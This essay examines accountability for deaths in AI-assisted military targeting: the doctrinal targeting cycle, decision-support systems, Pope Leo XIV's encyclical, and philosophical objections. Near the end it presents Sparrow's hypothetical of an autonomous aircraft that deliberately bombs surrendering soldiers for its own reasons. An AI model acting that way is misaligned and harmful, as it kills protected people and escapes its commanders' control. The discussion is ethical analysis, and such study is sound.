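# Human responsibility for deaths in AI-assisted targeting: the chain from command to killing

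## How a decision to kill is made, and what accountability needs from it

Armed forces choose what to attack through a process called targeting. Staff officers pick out people, buildings and equipment, check them against intelligence and law, match them to weapons and submit them to a commander for approval. A pilot or gun crew then carries out the attack. If the attack kills someone it should not have, the victim's family, the courts and the armed force itself all have reason to ask who decided what. They can get an answer only if there is a chain of responsibility, which is a series of human decisions, each made by an identifiable person, leading from an order to a death.

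Militaries now use software to find, rank and recommend targets, which can make the chain from command to killing hard to trace. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV demanded in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that the chain stay "identifiable and verifiable". Philosophers have debated a more radical worry, the responsibility gap, in which a machine helps cause a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed. Both the demand and the worry are hard to judge without knowing how the chain works when no such software is used.

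### One strike through the targeting cycle

In a hypothetical case, an air force at war bombs a warehouse where its analysts believe the enemy keeps rockets, across the road from a school. The bomb wrecks the warehouse and kills a family in the house behind it. The steps that led to the strike are part of the targeting cycle, which runs from setting the commander's aim to assessing the damage. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, from the same year, uses nearly the same ones.

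Politicians set limits before anyone looks at the warehouse. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves the broad sets of targets that the force may attack and the rules of engagement, which govern when it may use force. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns this guidance into objectives, such as stopping rocket fire on a particular city. The targeting annex of the operation plan records the result, along with who has authority to approve engagements. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, which draws on interviews and conversations with over fifty military practitioners, Ekelhof (2018) explains that this early work lets the staff trace each target back to a defined goal. Ekelhof also quotes an Air Force warning that people caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing", with no strategy behind the strikes.

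Analysts then find the warehouse and nominate it as a target. It goes on a list of candidates while they build an electronic target folder. The folder contains the warehouse's location, function and significance, images of the site, the likely harm to nearby civilians, and a judgement on whether destroying it would deprive the force of a source of intelligence. The folder and its entries in the targeting databases are used at every later stage and in later operations, so a mistake made here is passed on to everyone who relies on them.

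The target then goes through vetting and validation. Vetting checks whether the evidence that the warehouse is a rocket store is reliable, and the U.S. Air Force draws on the national intelligence agencies for this. Validation checks whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and be lawful. In NATO operations, a Target Validation Board does this, chaired by the force commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board places the warehouse on the joint target list or, if the strike needs special conditions, on a restricted list. The school belongs on the no-strike list, with hospitals and religious sites, and American rules require national-level approval to move it to a list of targets. These procedures protect the school only if somebody has entered it on the no-strike list and kept the entry current.

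Next, specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, how many, which fuze and which aim points would produce the intended damage. Their figures are statistical averages, not forecasts of where one bomb will land. Other analysts estimate the harm to civilians by a standard five-step method, using a software tool that the American joint forces have made mandatory. Computers were therefore part of the chain well before the present wave of AI. The target folder can rule out the aim points closest to the school or limit the size of bomb used there. In the invented case, an analyst should also have noticed the house at this stage.

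A legal adviser reviews the result. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and the adviser says whether this strike would comply. The U.S. Air Force stresses that commanders and operators make the final targeting decisions, not the lawyers who advise them. The most useful rule for an investigator is NATO's requirement that staff keep formal records of the decision-making process and of any advice given in it, above all while they develop targets and when the commander decides. If staff follow this rule, the file shows what the lawyer knew about the house and what he or she told the commander.

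The commander approves a prioritised target list, which is a formal order to attack. Commanders can delegate the authority to approve particular engagements, and the delegate can sometimes pass it on again, so the person who approves an engagement may rank well below the commander. An air tasking order then assigns the warehouse to a squadron. Mission planners there check the coordinates, elevations and fuze settings, and the aircrew drops the bomb. NATO expects those who carry out an attack, including the aircrew, to rely on the facts they have and on those "they should reasonably have obtained", and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

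After the strike, analysts assess whether the warehouse is out of use and whether to strike it again. They are also supposed to document the actual harm to civilians, and the doctrine provides for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. Any later review of the file depends on this last step, because nobody has a reason to open the folder, the legal advice or the estimate if a family's death was never recorded.

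This slower process is called deliberate targeting. When a rocket launcher appears on a road and may be gone in an hour, staff use dynamic targeting, which compresses the same steps into the current period of operations, usually a day. NATO acknowledges that commanders may have to accept more risk for the most urgent targets.

Doctrine describes how officers are meant to work, and a real headquarters will fall short of it. In practice, according to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The commander who approves the warehouse as a target has very probably never studied the raw evidence. It is reasonable for the commander to rely on other people's work because each of them had a task, left a record and can be questioned about it.

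### Where AI enters

AI can be used at almost every one of these steps. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used image recognition to sort through drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the use of its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the American air campaign that began in February 2026. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture. It could list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, identify the unit best placed to strike and propose the munitions. After a strike it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, said commanders had previously consulted eight or nine systems and could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one.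 The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

A targeting program that combines on one screen the steps once handled at separate desks might keep a better log than the systems it replaced. But it also removes the handovers between desks, each of which gave someone a chance to object.

Only the first step, setting the overall aim, remains largely untouched by AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider AI's direct use there more of an aspiration than a reality. They sort the software by whether it describes a situation, predicts what will happen, or recommends an action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, similarly distinguishes systems that gather and display battlefield data from systems, such as Maven, that suggest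 what to do. The distinction is useful but not clean, because software can shape a decision without recommending anything. If a program shows an analyst forty buildings out of four thousand, the analyst will never look at the other 3,960. Blanchard and Bruun likewise point out that software that sets priorities influences which potential targets people see at all.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines the newest systems, agents built on large language models. These programs take a goal in plain language, plan the steps and carry them out. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks carries a hostage and ask which one. The agent could then direct sensors, weigh conflicting reports and return a probable answer. Davidovic argues that this moves initiative (what to look for next) and interpretation (what the evidence means) from people to software,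 and that a human who judges only the end product no longer judges anything that matters in that part of the process. Davidovic grants that it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents.

Commanders have always acted on other people's interpretations, as Ekelhof's figure of 85 to 90 percent reflects. But replacing a human analyst with an AI agent changes whom an investigator can question. The investigator could ask an analyst why she took the warehouse for a rocket store, and hold her to her answer. If an agent made the interpretation, the investigator has to find the people who chose, tested and trusted it, and they may have made those decisions years earlier.

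All the software described so far is decision support, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sari (2026) notes that most definitions are based on this capacity. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a human believes the output and acts on it.

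The human decisions therefore come at different points in the chain of responsibility. With decision support, somebody approved an attack on this particular warehouse, whereas with an autonomous weapon, somebody approved a type of target, an area and a length of time, possibly without anyone ever considering the warehouse itself. To examine the second kind of approval, an investigator has to look at the weapon's settings and at what the operator could foresee when switching it on.

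The same equipment can function as a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Automation bias can also turn one into the other without any change of setting. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it, and under time pressure it can reduce an operator to approving whatever comes up. Blanchard and Bruun call the result a de facto autonomous weapon. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems may support identification, the choice of weapons and estimates of civilian harm, but holds that where the law calls for a decision,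 their output "can inform but must not replace human judgement". A recorded approval does not show whether the output informed the operator's judgement or replaced it.

### Four senses of responsibility

Responsibility for the family's death can be causal, moral, legal or institutional. Causal responsibility requires only having contributed to the death. The pilot has it, as do the analyst who wrote the folder and the technician who fitted the fuze, and a faulty program can have it too. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew, what they could have found out, and whether they had a real chance to act differently. Legal responsibility exists where a rule attaches consequences to conduct. The rule may concern a soldier's crime, a superior's failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes (command responsibility), or a state's obligation to make reparation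 for a wrong. Institutional responsibility comes with a post. The holder must check, sign, explain and put things right, and answers to superiors for doing so.

Causing a death, deserving blame for it, being guilty of a crime and answering for an institutional failure often don't fall on the same person. Suppose the pilot had no way of knowing about the house, and the analyst who estimated the harm worked from an old photograph that nobody had told her was old. The pilot caused the deaths but deserves no blame, the analyst may deserve a little, and possibly nobody committed a crime. The officer in charge of keeping the imagery current still has to answer for an institutional failure, which will lead to more deaths if it isn't corrected.

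Governments debate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that the states in this treaty have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Blanchard and Bruun think the rule about accountability also applies to decision support. Under that rule, a computer cannot be held accountable for a death, but the rule does not specify which person is.

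Yet identifying the person matters in each sense, for different reasons. Blame is fair only if it rests on what a particular person knew and could do. Without that basis, investigators tend to blame whoever was closest to the explosion or lowest in rank. The threat of punishment deters an officer from signing carelessly only if the officer expects that someone could later trace the death to the signature. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, obliges states to investigate and repress serious violations, and they cannot repress a violation if investigators cannot establish who did what. Correcting errors requires knowing which link in the chain failed, since more accurate bombs will not help if the fault lay in the photograph.

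The family's surviving relatives have a claim as well. They are owed an answer: what happened, why, and who stands behind that account.

Not all of these purposes require public names. Civil air-accident investigators find out why aircraft crash without apportioning blame, partly because people talk more freely that way, and a state can compensate a family without disclosing who flew the aircraft. But each purpose requires that somebody with the right to investigate can identify the relevant link in the chain. How widely that link's identity should be known may differ between a criminal court and a safety board.

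### Opacity and many hands

Sometimes nobody can find the link because the people involved cannot see why the system made a recommendation. This opacity can come from the model, the data or official secrecy.

A machine-learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training until the outputs fit the examples, rather than readable rules such as "warehouse with three lorries at night means rockets". Blanchard and Bruun point to the lack of methods for evaluating when and how such systems will fail, and note that some faults come to light only after serious harm. The commander knows no more than the relatives about why the model ranked a particular building highest, and the engineers may know little more. Testing the model against known cases can show how often it errs, but cannot by itself explain that ranking.

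Missing data history is a more basic problem, and it would be just as damaging in a card index. The folder lists the warehouse as a rocket store but doesn't show who first wrote that, on what evidence, or when anybody last checked. In February 2026, an American cruise missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps had failed to show that the site, once part of a base, had long since been converted to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played any part. Even a perfectly transparent model would not protect against an outdated entry like that. It helps to record a date, a source and a name for every item, and to make somebody responsible for rechecking them.

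With secrecy, by contrast, the commander may see everything while the relatives, the press and most courts see nothing. The U.S. Air Force publishes its targeting doctrine, but refers readers to classified instructions for the full contents of a target folder and the procedure for approving politically sensitive targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which surveys military AI by type, relies on educated guesses about some systems because of this secrecy. Armed forces have good reason not to publish a target folder, since it can expose an informant or a sensor, but that is not a reason to refuse an inquiry by investigators with security clearance. Secrecy is the only one of the three obstacles that a government can remove by deciding to.

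Even with every record open, the problem of many hands remains: it is hard to blame anyone for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. An analyst nominated the warehouse, another vetted it, a board validated it, a third analyst estimated the harm, a lawyer advised, a commander signed, a planner chose the final approach and a pilot released the bomb. Each could reasonably trust the one before. Some may have worked on another continent, because air forces divide much of this work among specialist centres at home and abroad. The traditional military remedy is to make one person answerable for the whole. NATO's doctrine makes commanders responsible for targeting, but places the duty to comply with the law on governments and on individuals at every level.

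Software adds people to the chain who are further from the strike: those who labelled the training images, the engineers who built the model, the officials who bought it, and whoever decided how strong a match must be before a building appears on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun observe that decisions about what counts as a target can move back into design and development. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency as distributed between humans and machines, in many locations and across networked systems. When many people contribute to an outcome, several may each be partly at fault, so this distribution does not by itself create a responsibility gap. The difficulty is in finding those people and weighing their shares of the fault. Good records make that easier, but if there are deaths for which nobody was at fault, records can only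 confirm it.

### Four questions for any strike

An inquiry into an actual strike can test the chain with four questions.

1. Who decided? The answer should name the people who nominated, validated, approved and released, and should say who set up any software they relied on. A rank or an office is only the beginning of an answer.

2. What did they know, and what could they have checked? A commander who had ten minutes and access to the imagery is in a different position from one who had ten seconds and a coloured dot on a map. If the system gave its users no means of checking, the question passes to those who put it into service in that state.

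3. Can anyone reconstruct the decision? This is a matter of traceability, the property of a system that lets investigators work out afterwards how a decision came about. It covers the software's outputs and the version in use, the age and origin of the data, the legal advice, and what the humans did with all of it.

4. Who answered for it? Somebody may have stood trial, lost a command, rewritten a procedure, paid compensation or explained the death to the relatives. These are different things, and an armed force can do one of them thoroughly and leave the rest undone.

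The answers may differ. In the warehouse case, there may be a record of which commander gave approval and proof that the commander checked everything they could, even though no one can say where the old photograph came from and no one has ever written to the family's relatives.

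## Pope Leo XIV's demand for an identifiable chain of responsibility

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is the first encyclical to deal at length with AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching on a moral or social question, and it is among the most significant teachings a pope can issue (JURIST, *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*, 2026). Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. He addressed it to everyone, not only to the world's 1.4 billion Catholics (Maryann Cusimano Love, *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

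An encyclical does not legally bind armies. It has authority over the consciences of Catholics, though even they may argue with it. Craig Albert, a Catholic who teaches intelligence and security studies, writes in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026) that he cannot treat the encyclical as just another op-ed, but he disagrees with part of it. For people outside the Church, the strength of its claims depends on the reasons Leo gives for them.

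### Paragraphs 197 to 200

Most of the letter concerns work, the economy and human dignity, but four paragraphs deal with AI in weapons. In paragraph 197 Leo writes that autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, which makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. He thinks this violates the principle that a state may use force only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He therefore requires anyone who develops or uses AI in warfare to observe "the most rigorous ethical constraints", which restricts military AI without banning it.

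Leo is stricter in paragraph 198, where he writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". He argues that AI brings conflict on faster, makes it more impersonal, turns defence into the prediction of threats and reduces victims to data. It also gets people used to seeing violence as inevitable and needing only to be optimised. His central reason is that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

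National Catholic Reporter's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* reports that Leo also urges engineers to instil "values and sound judgment", as far as possible, in the systems they build. Another phrase from the letter, quoted by Scheffer in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, suggests that he wants these systems to support human judgement, because he hopes they will help people "to listen to their own consciences". This reading would resolve the apparent contradiction with the idea that judgement is beyond a machine. For example, a program that warns an officer about a nearby school reflects its makers' values but leaves the judgement to the officer.

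Leo sets three criteria for military AI: personal responsibility, time for moral judgement, and the protection of civilians, which is already a duty under the law of war. Personal responsibility means that the chain of responsibility must be "identifiable and verifiable", and that those who "design, train, authorize and employ" the technology must answer for it. Time for moral judgement is hard to find in a fast campaign. Klare reports a rate of about 340 targets a day for the American air war against Iran, which would have given a single officer working around the clock about four minutes for each. Many officers shared the work, so the actual time per target may have been quite different, but nobody can claim there was time to judge without knowing that figure.

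He also sets three requirements. First, it must be possible to retrace decisions. Second, nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and it must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) highlights the latter phrase. Third, the world needs a shared framework of rules. The American bishops' guide to these paragraphs, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), says the framework is meant to curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure.

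### From moral judgement to a list of people

Put in order, the argument has six steps.

1. A decision to kill someone is a moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement takes conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. A computer only calculates and has none of these.
3. So a person must make the decision.
4. If that person cannot see how a system reached its output, it becomes easier to abdicate responsibility and leave the decision to the system.
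5. People who never see the target also shape the output, because they designed the system, trained it or authorised its use.
6. So all of them must answer for their part, along with the user, and others must be able to check who did what.

Steps 1 to 3 depend on a view of what a person is. Leo can hold this view and still accept that a targeting staff already calculates a great deal about bombs and civilian deaths. The staff can calculate that a bomb will probably kill four civilians, but no formula determines whether four deaths are too many for one rocket store. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, made the same point to the states in the Geneva weapons convention in November 2026. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), it argued that both proportionality and the distinction between fighters and civilians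 require human virtues that no machine can exercise. The claim is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction. Telling a tank from a bus is classification, which machines may do well, but deciding whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender is much closer to what Leo has in mind.

Step 4 is a claim about how people behave, so evidence could count against it. Leo had already made this claim in December 2025, when he warned of a growing tendency among political and military leaders to evade responsibility as they hand more decisions about life and death to machines, as Payne (2026) recalls in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the Red Cross committee's blog, raises a similar concern about distance, because the human who authorised the system never has to confront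 the killing. Distance and opacity are different problems, however, since a drone pilot on another continent may watch the victim for hours, while an officer a mile from the front may approve a target that appears only as a dot on a map.

Step 5 follows from Leo's general claim that technology is never neutral, since the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" leave their mark on it. His list of people who must answer for weapons omits financiers and regulators, although an official who cut the testing budget may have contributed more to a wrongful death than the person who labelled the images.

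Steps 4 to 6 do not depend on the theology. Someone who expects machines to become capable of moral judgement can still want engineers and commanders to answer for what they built and used. The steps only partly address the problem of many hands. An inquiry can use Leo's list to see where to look, but not to decide how to divide the blame between an engineer who set a threshold too low and a commander who never asked what it was. And if everybody in the chain shares responsibility, each may feel very little of it.

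### A complete record of a careless decision

Suppose a program rates the warehouse from the earlier example as a probable rocket store. It logs the model version, the images, the score, the name of the officer who approved the strike and the time of approval, which is eight seconds after the recommendation appeared. An investigator can retrace every step, so the chain is identifiable and verifiable even though the officer made no judgment about the target.

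Leo's criteria rule this case out. He asks for self-aware control and time to judge as well as retraceable decisions. A record of the decision helps the relatives, who want an account, and anyone who might die in the next strike if nobody corrects the fault. But the family in the house is protected only if someone understands enough to refuse the strike before the bomb falls. A good log can have some effect beforehand, because an officer who knows it will show an eight-second review may take longer. But an officer who spends ten minutes looking at a score, without access to the images behind it, understands no more than before.

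Conversely, a commander may study the evidence all night, ask for new photographs and decide conscientiously, but write nothing down, so that nobody could later tell this commander from a careless one.

Leo does not specify how much the person approving a strike must understand. Full understanding cannot be required, because commanders already rely on analysts whose thinking they can inspect no better than a neural network's. But an analyst can give her reasons and answer for them. An achievable standard that fits Leo's words would require whoever approves a strike to know what evidence the recommendation rests on and how often such recommendations prove wrong in similar conditions, and to have the time and authority to refuse. Leo gives no measure for "effective" or "self-aware", so an armed force could declare that it complies while changing very little.

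A later speech supports the more demanding reading. At an AI conference in the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Leo asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, quotes the speech at length. "Informed" is clearer than "self-aware", since an officer can be aware of approving something and know nothing about it. But "oversight" is weaker than the encyclical's "control", and it may be wrong to read much into either change.

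### Whether "opaque" covers decision support

The phrase "opaque or automated processes" covers processes that have either property. An autonomous weapon is automated whether or not anyone understands it. A decision-support system is not automated in that sense but may well be opaque, and it is unclear whether Leo meant to condemn it as well.

Most readers have applied the passage to autonomous weapons. The USCCB uses them as its main example and contrasts them with drones that human operators control remotely. Human Rights Watch connects the encyclical with its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Holy See's proposals in Geneva also concern these weapons, but they are the subject on the agenda there, so the proposals do not show how broadly the encyclical applies.

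Several of Leo's phrases fit decision-support software better than autonomous weapons. He refers to reducing people to data and predicting threats, and software that ranks suspected fighters does both without firing anything. He also wants responsibility for AI systems defined at every stage, down to those who "rely on them for concrete decisions", who are by definition using decision support.

Leo forbids delegating the decision, but an officer who receives a recommendation has not necessarily delegated it. If an unexplained alert leads an analyst to order new images, question the source and find rockets, a person has decided on evidence they could examine. But if the officer approves every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if the form records them as the officer's. Decision support is therefore acceptable on Leo's terms as long as people use it to inform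 their own judgment, and an inquiry would have to establish how they used it in each case.

It makes more sense to read "opaque" as describing output that the people who decide cannot check against other information. If the word referred to the inside of the model, Leo would have ruled out nearly all modern image recognition in targeting, including systems that only warn of civilians. An ordinary database entry with no date or source would also count as opaque under the first reading, which matters because outdated data may have led to the strike on the school in Minab.

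The word "automated" is also a problem, because armed forces and the Vatican disagree about what counts as handing a decision to a machine. ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, a Catholic commentary by Craig Hesketh, quotes a Pentagon briefing paper of March 2026, according to which human judgement over lethal force does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. On that view, the officer who switches on an autonomous weapon has made the decision. But Leo's account of moral judgement includes recognising the other as a person, and an officer who approves a category of target, an area and a six-hour period has not considered any particular person.

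Taken literally, though, Pope Leo's ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines would also cover a battery that automatically shoots down incoming rockets. The Holy See was more precise in its working paper of November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, with a specific prohibition on those "that target human beings" or that can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. InfoVaticana adds that a binding treaty would regulate the rest. A rocket-defence battery might be regulated rather than prohibited if no aircraft carrying people was likely to cross its path.

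### What the Vatican had said before

Much of this predates Leo's papacy. The Holy See takes part in the Geneva convention's meetings as a state would. In May 2014 its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, told experts there that the new weapons would call into question the humanity of societies that relied on machines (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). By 2021 the Holy See was also making the argument about calculation. It said that year that the human capacity for moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and that nobody can program it into a machine (quoted in National Catholic Register, *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*).

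In 2021 the Holy See explained what it meant by meaningful human supervision. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Vatican News, 2021) reports Monsignor Putzer's statement that a weapon must never be able to contradict the purpose a human authority had set for it. This is a fairly weak condition, because a weapon can serve exactly the purpose its commander gave it and still kill the wrong people.

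In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, wrote that remote control had made people less aware of the devastation weapons cause and of "the burden of responsibility for their use". The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* repeats the passage and adds that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. In March 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero explained in Geneva that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot be held accountable, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

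In a speech to the G7 leaders that June, Francis distinguished between choosing and deciding. A program chooses when it picks an option by fixed criteria or by statistics. A human being can also decide, which involves weighing what is at stake. He said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Balestrero repeated the distinction in Geneva in August, in the statement printed in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024). Leo's sentence about judgement and calculation is a shorter version of the same distinction.

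The closest forerunner of Leo's demand is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. Leo takes from it the point that autonomous weapons make war more feasible. The note also said that deep neural networks are hard to understand, which makes it difficult to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, and it called for accountability at each stage of decisions made with AI. It made these last two points about AI in general, outside its passages on war.

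The call for a ban and the idea that a machine cannot bear responsibility both predate May 2026. Earlier statements on weapons mostly explained why a machine could not be responsible. Leo names the people who are, from the designer to the user, and adds that others must be able to verify that responsibility. He also uses the word "opaque", which extends the Vatican's concern from weapons that fire by themselves to software that people rely on but cannot examine. He put all this into an encyclical, which ranks well above a diplomat's speech or a departmental note.

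### After the encyclical

In August 2026 the Vatican published Leo's message for the January 2027 World Day of Peace. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an* gives the message's theme as disarming technology and serving peace, with politics as a responsibility to take precautions. Leo reminds politicians of their moral responsibility and asks states to agree jointly to preserve human accountability where lives are at stake. This moves attention towards the start of the chain, because a government that buys a system without asking how anyone will investigate its errors is already making a decision about accountability, long before the system is used in a strike.

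In the October speech, Leo went further on what should happen after a mistake. Besides a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, he called for independent oversight that would allow people to examine and challenge decisions about AI, with "appropriate remedies for any harm caused". Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* also reports his demand for clear responsibilities. An air force that owns the records may be able to verify the chain of responsibility when nobody else can. If outsiders could examine and challenge a decision, the chain would be "verifiable" to the relatives of the dead as well, and remedies would oblige somebody to put things right.

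Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He said such proposals risk obscuring human responsibility and would leave those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". If a court could find the targeting program itself guilty over a strike, for example, the commander, the designer and the ministry might all go unpunished.

In its November paper the Holy See also warned that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid escalation. Even with an excellent record, an inquiry might then find no one at fault, because each side's designers and commanders could have acted reasonably on what they knew while the harm came from the interaction between their systems.

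### Objections

Albert wants democracies to go on developing military AI, but with much stronger guardrails. Like Leo, he starts from the dignity of the person, but he argues that protecting it requires democratic societies to be ready to use AI responsibly in war. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, largely welcomes the encyclical but raises the hard case of Ukraine, which has used AI in autonomous weapons to defend itself against Russian aggression. He thinks few people would deny such weapons to a nation fighting for its survival.

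Leo and Albert agree more than they appear to. Ethical constraints on military AI presuppose that some military AI exists, and a traceable record with a responsible person at every stage would be a strong guardrail by both their standards. They disagree about restraint that puts a defender at a disadvantage. If the enemy's drones select their targets in a second, a defender who insists on human judgement for each shot may lose soldiers, or the war. Leo's answer is the shared framework, under which both sides accept the same limits. That is a good answer once the framework exists, but until then a state under attack has to accept the disadvantage alone, and Leo does little in the encyclical to explain how it could.

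The major powers are moving away from restraint. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports the Vatican's February appeal at the Conference on Disarmament alongside a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces to build AI and autonomy more fully into planning, tactics and experiments. This shift strengthens both Albert's case for preparing and Leo's case for rules, because each country's preparations give other countries a reason to hurry.

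Another objection is that AI could save civilians. Scheffer imagines a weapon that, in the last seconds before impact, distinguishes civilians from soldiers and changes course to hit only the military target. This is only partly compatible with Leo's rule, because a program that steers a weapon towards someone else chooses who dies. A program that can only call off an attack makes no lethal decision, and if it errs, the commander can try again.

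If such weapons killed fewer civilians than human crews do, Leo's ban would still apply, since it does not depend on error rates. His criterion of protecting civilians would then conflict with his criterion of personal responsibility. Someone who judges by the number of deaths would find it perverse to accept more of them so that a human conscience can be involved in each. Leo could reply that cheaper strikes with fewer civilian deaths make it easier to go to war, so total deaths may rise even as deaths per strike fall. That prediction may be right, but a long record of accurate weapons sparing civilians would weigh against it. His demand for a verifiable chain of responsibility is easier to defend, because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong family, and their relatives are owed an explanation however rare such errors are.

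The sharpest dispute among Catholics is about paragraph 192, a few pages before the passages on AI, where Leo calls just war theory "outdated". The theory sets conditions for a justified war, among them a proper authority, a grave and certain aggression, the failure of peaceful means, a serious prospect of success, and no evils greater than those the war would prevent. Leo complains that people have too often invoked it to excuse wars of every sort, but he makes an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense".

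Albert takes this as a claim that war itself is unacceptable, and does not agree that just war theory is outdated. Scheffer thinks Leo is right to refuse leaders this justification. InfoVaticana reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia in November, said the Pope considers the theory superseded. *Just war in the age of AI* (Tobias Winright and four other writers, The Tablet, 2026) replies that declaring the theory outdated does not remove the need to ask when strict self-defence permits armed force.

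Winright and his colleagues have the stronger argument, and Leo's footnote supports it. In the excerpts reprinted by the Council of Centers on Jewish-Christian Relations, or CCJR (2026), Leo recalls the Catechism's "rigorous conditions" for legitimate defence and warns against stretching them to cover "preventive" attacks. Most of the old conditions therefore survive as conditions for defence, but Leo rejects their use as a general licence. This is relevant to his concern about AI, because software that predicts threats can make a preventive attack look like self-defence. He fears that the digital revolution blurs "the fine line between protection and aggression" (Angelus News, 2026).

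The quarrel matters less for the chain of responsibility than its intensity suggests, because it is mainly about when a state may go to war, while paragraphs 198 to 200 concern who answers for the killing once a war has begun. Leo still relies on proportionality and respect for civilian lives, and complains that people now treat them as naïve relics. A country that is strictly defending itself can still bomb the wrong house, and its officers would have the same duty to explain how they came to do it.

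## The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's killing

Pope Leo wants designers, commanders and users to answer for what military AI does, which assumes that at least one of them deserves to. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, none of them deserves to answer for what it does, and that armies therefore ought not to use it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think he is wrong but call this the most important argument against such weapons.

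### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, made clear that they want to surrender, and pose no threat. He stipulates that the machine fully understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, which rules out a targeting error or a garbled order. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it was taking revenge for robots destroyed in an earlier fight. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

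Sparrow treats it as a basic condition of fighting justly that someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths. Without that, he writes, an army treats its enemy "like vermin". He also supports this condition by appealing to the relatives' claim to an answer and the need to prosecute war crimes.

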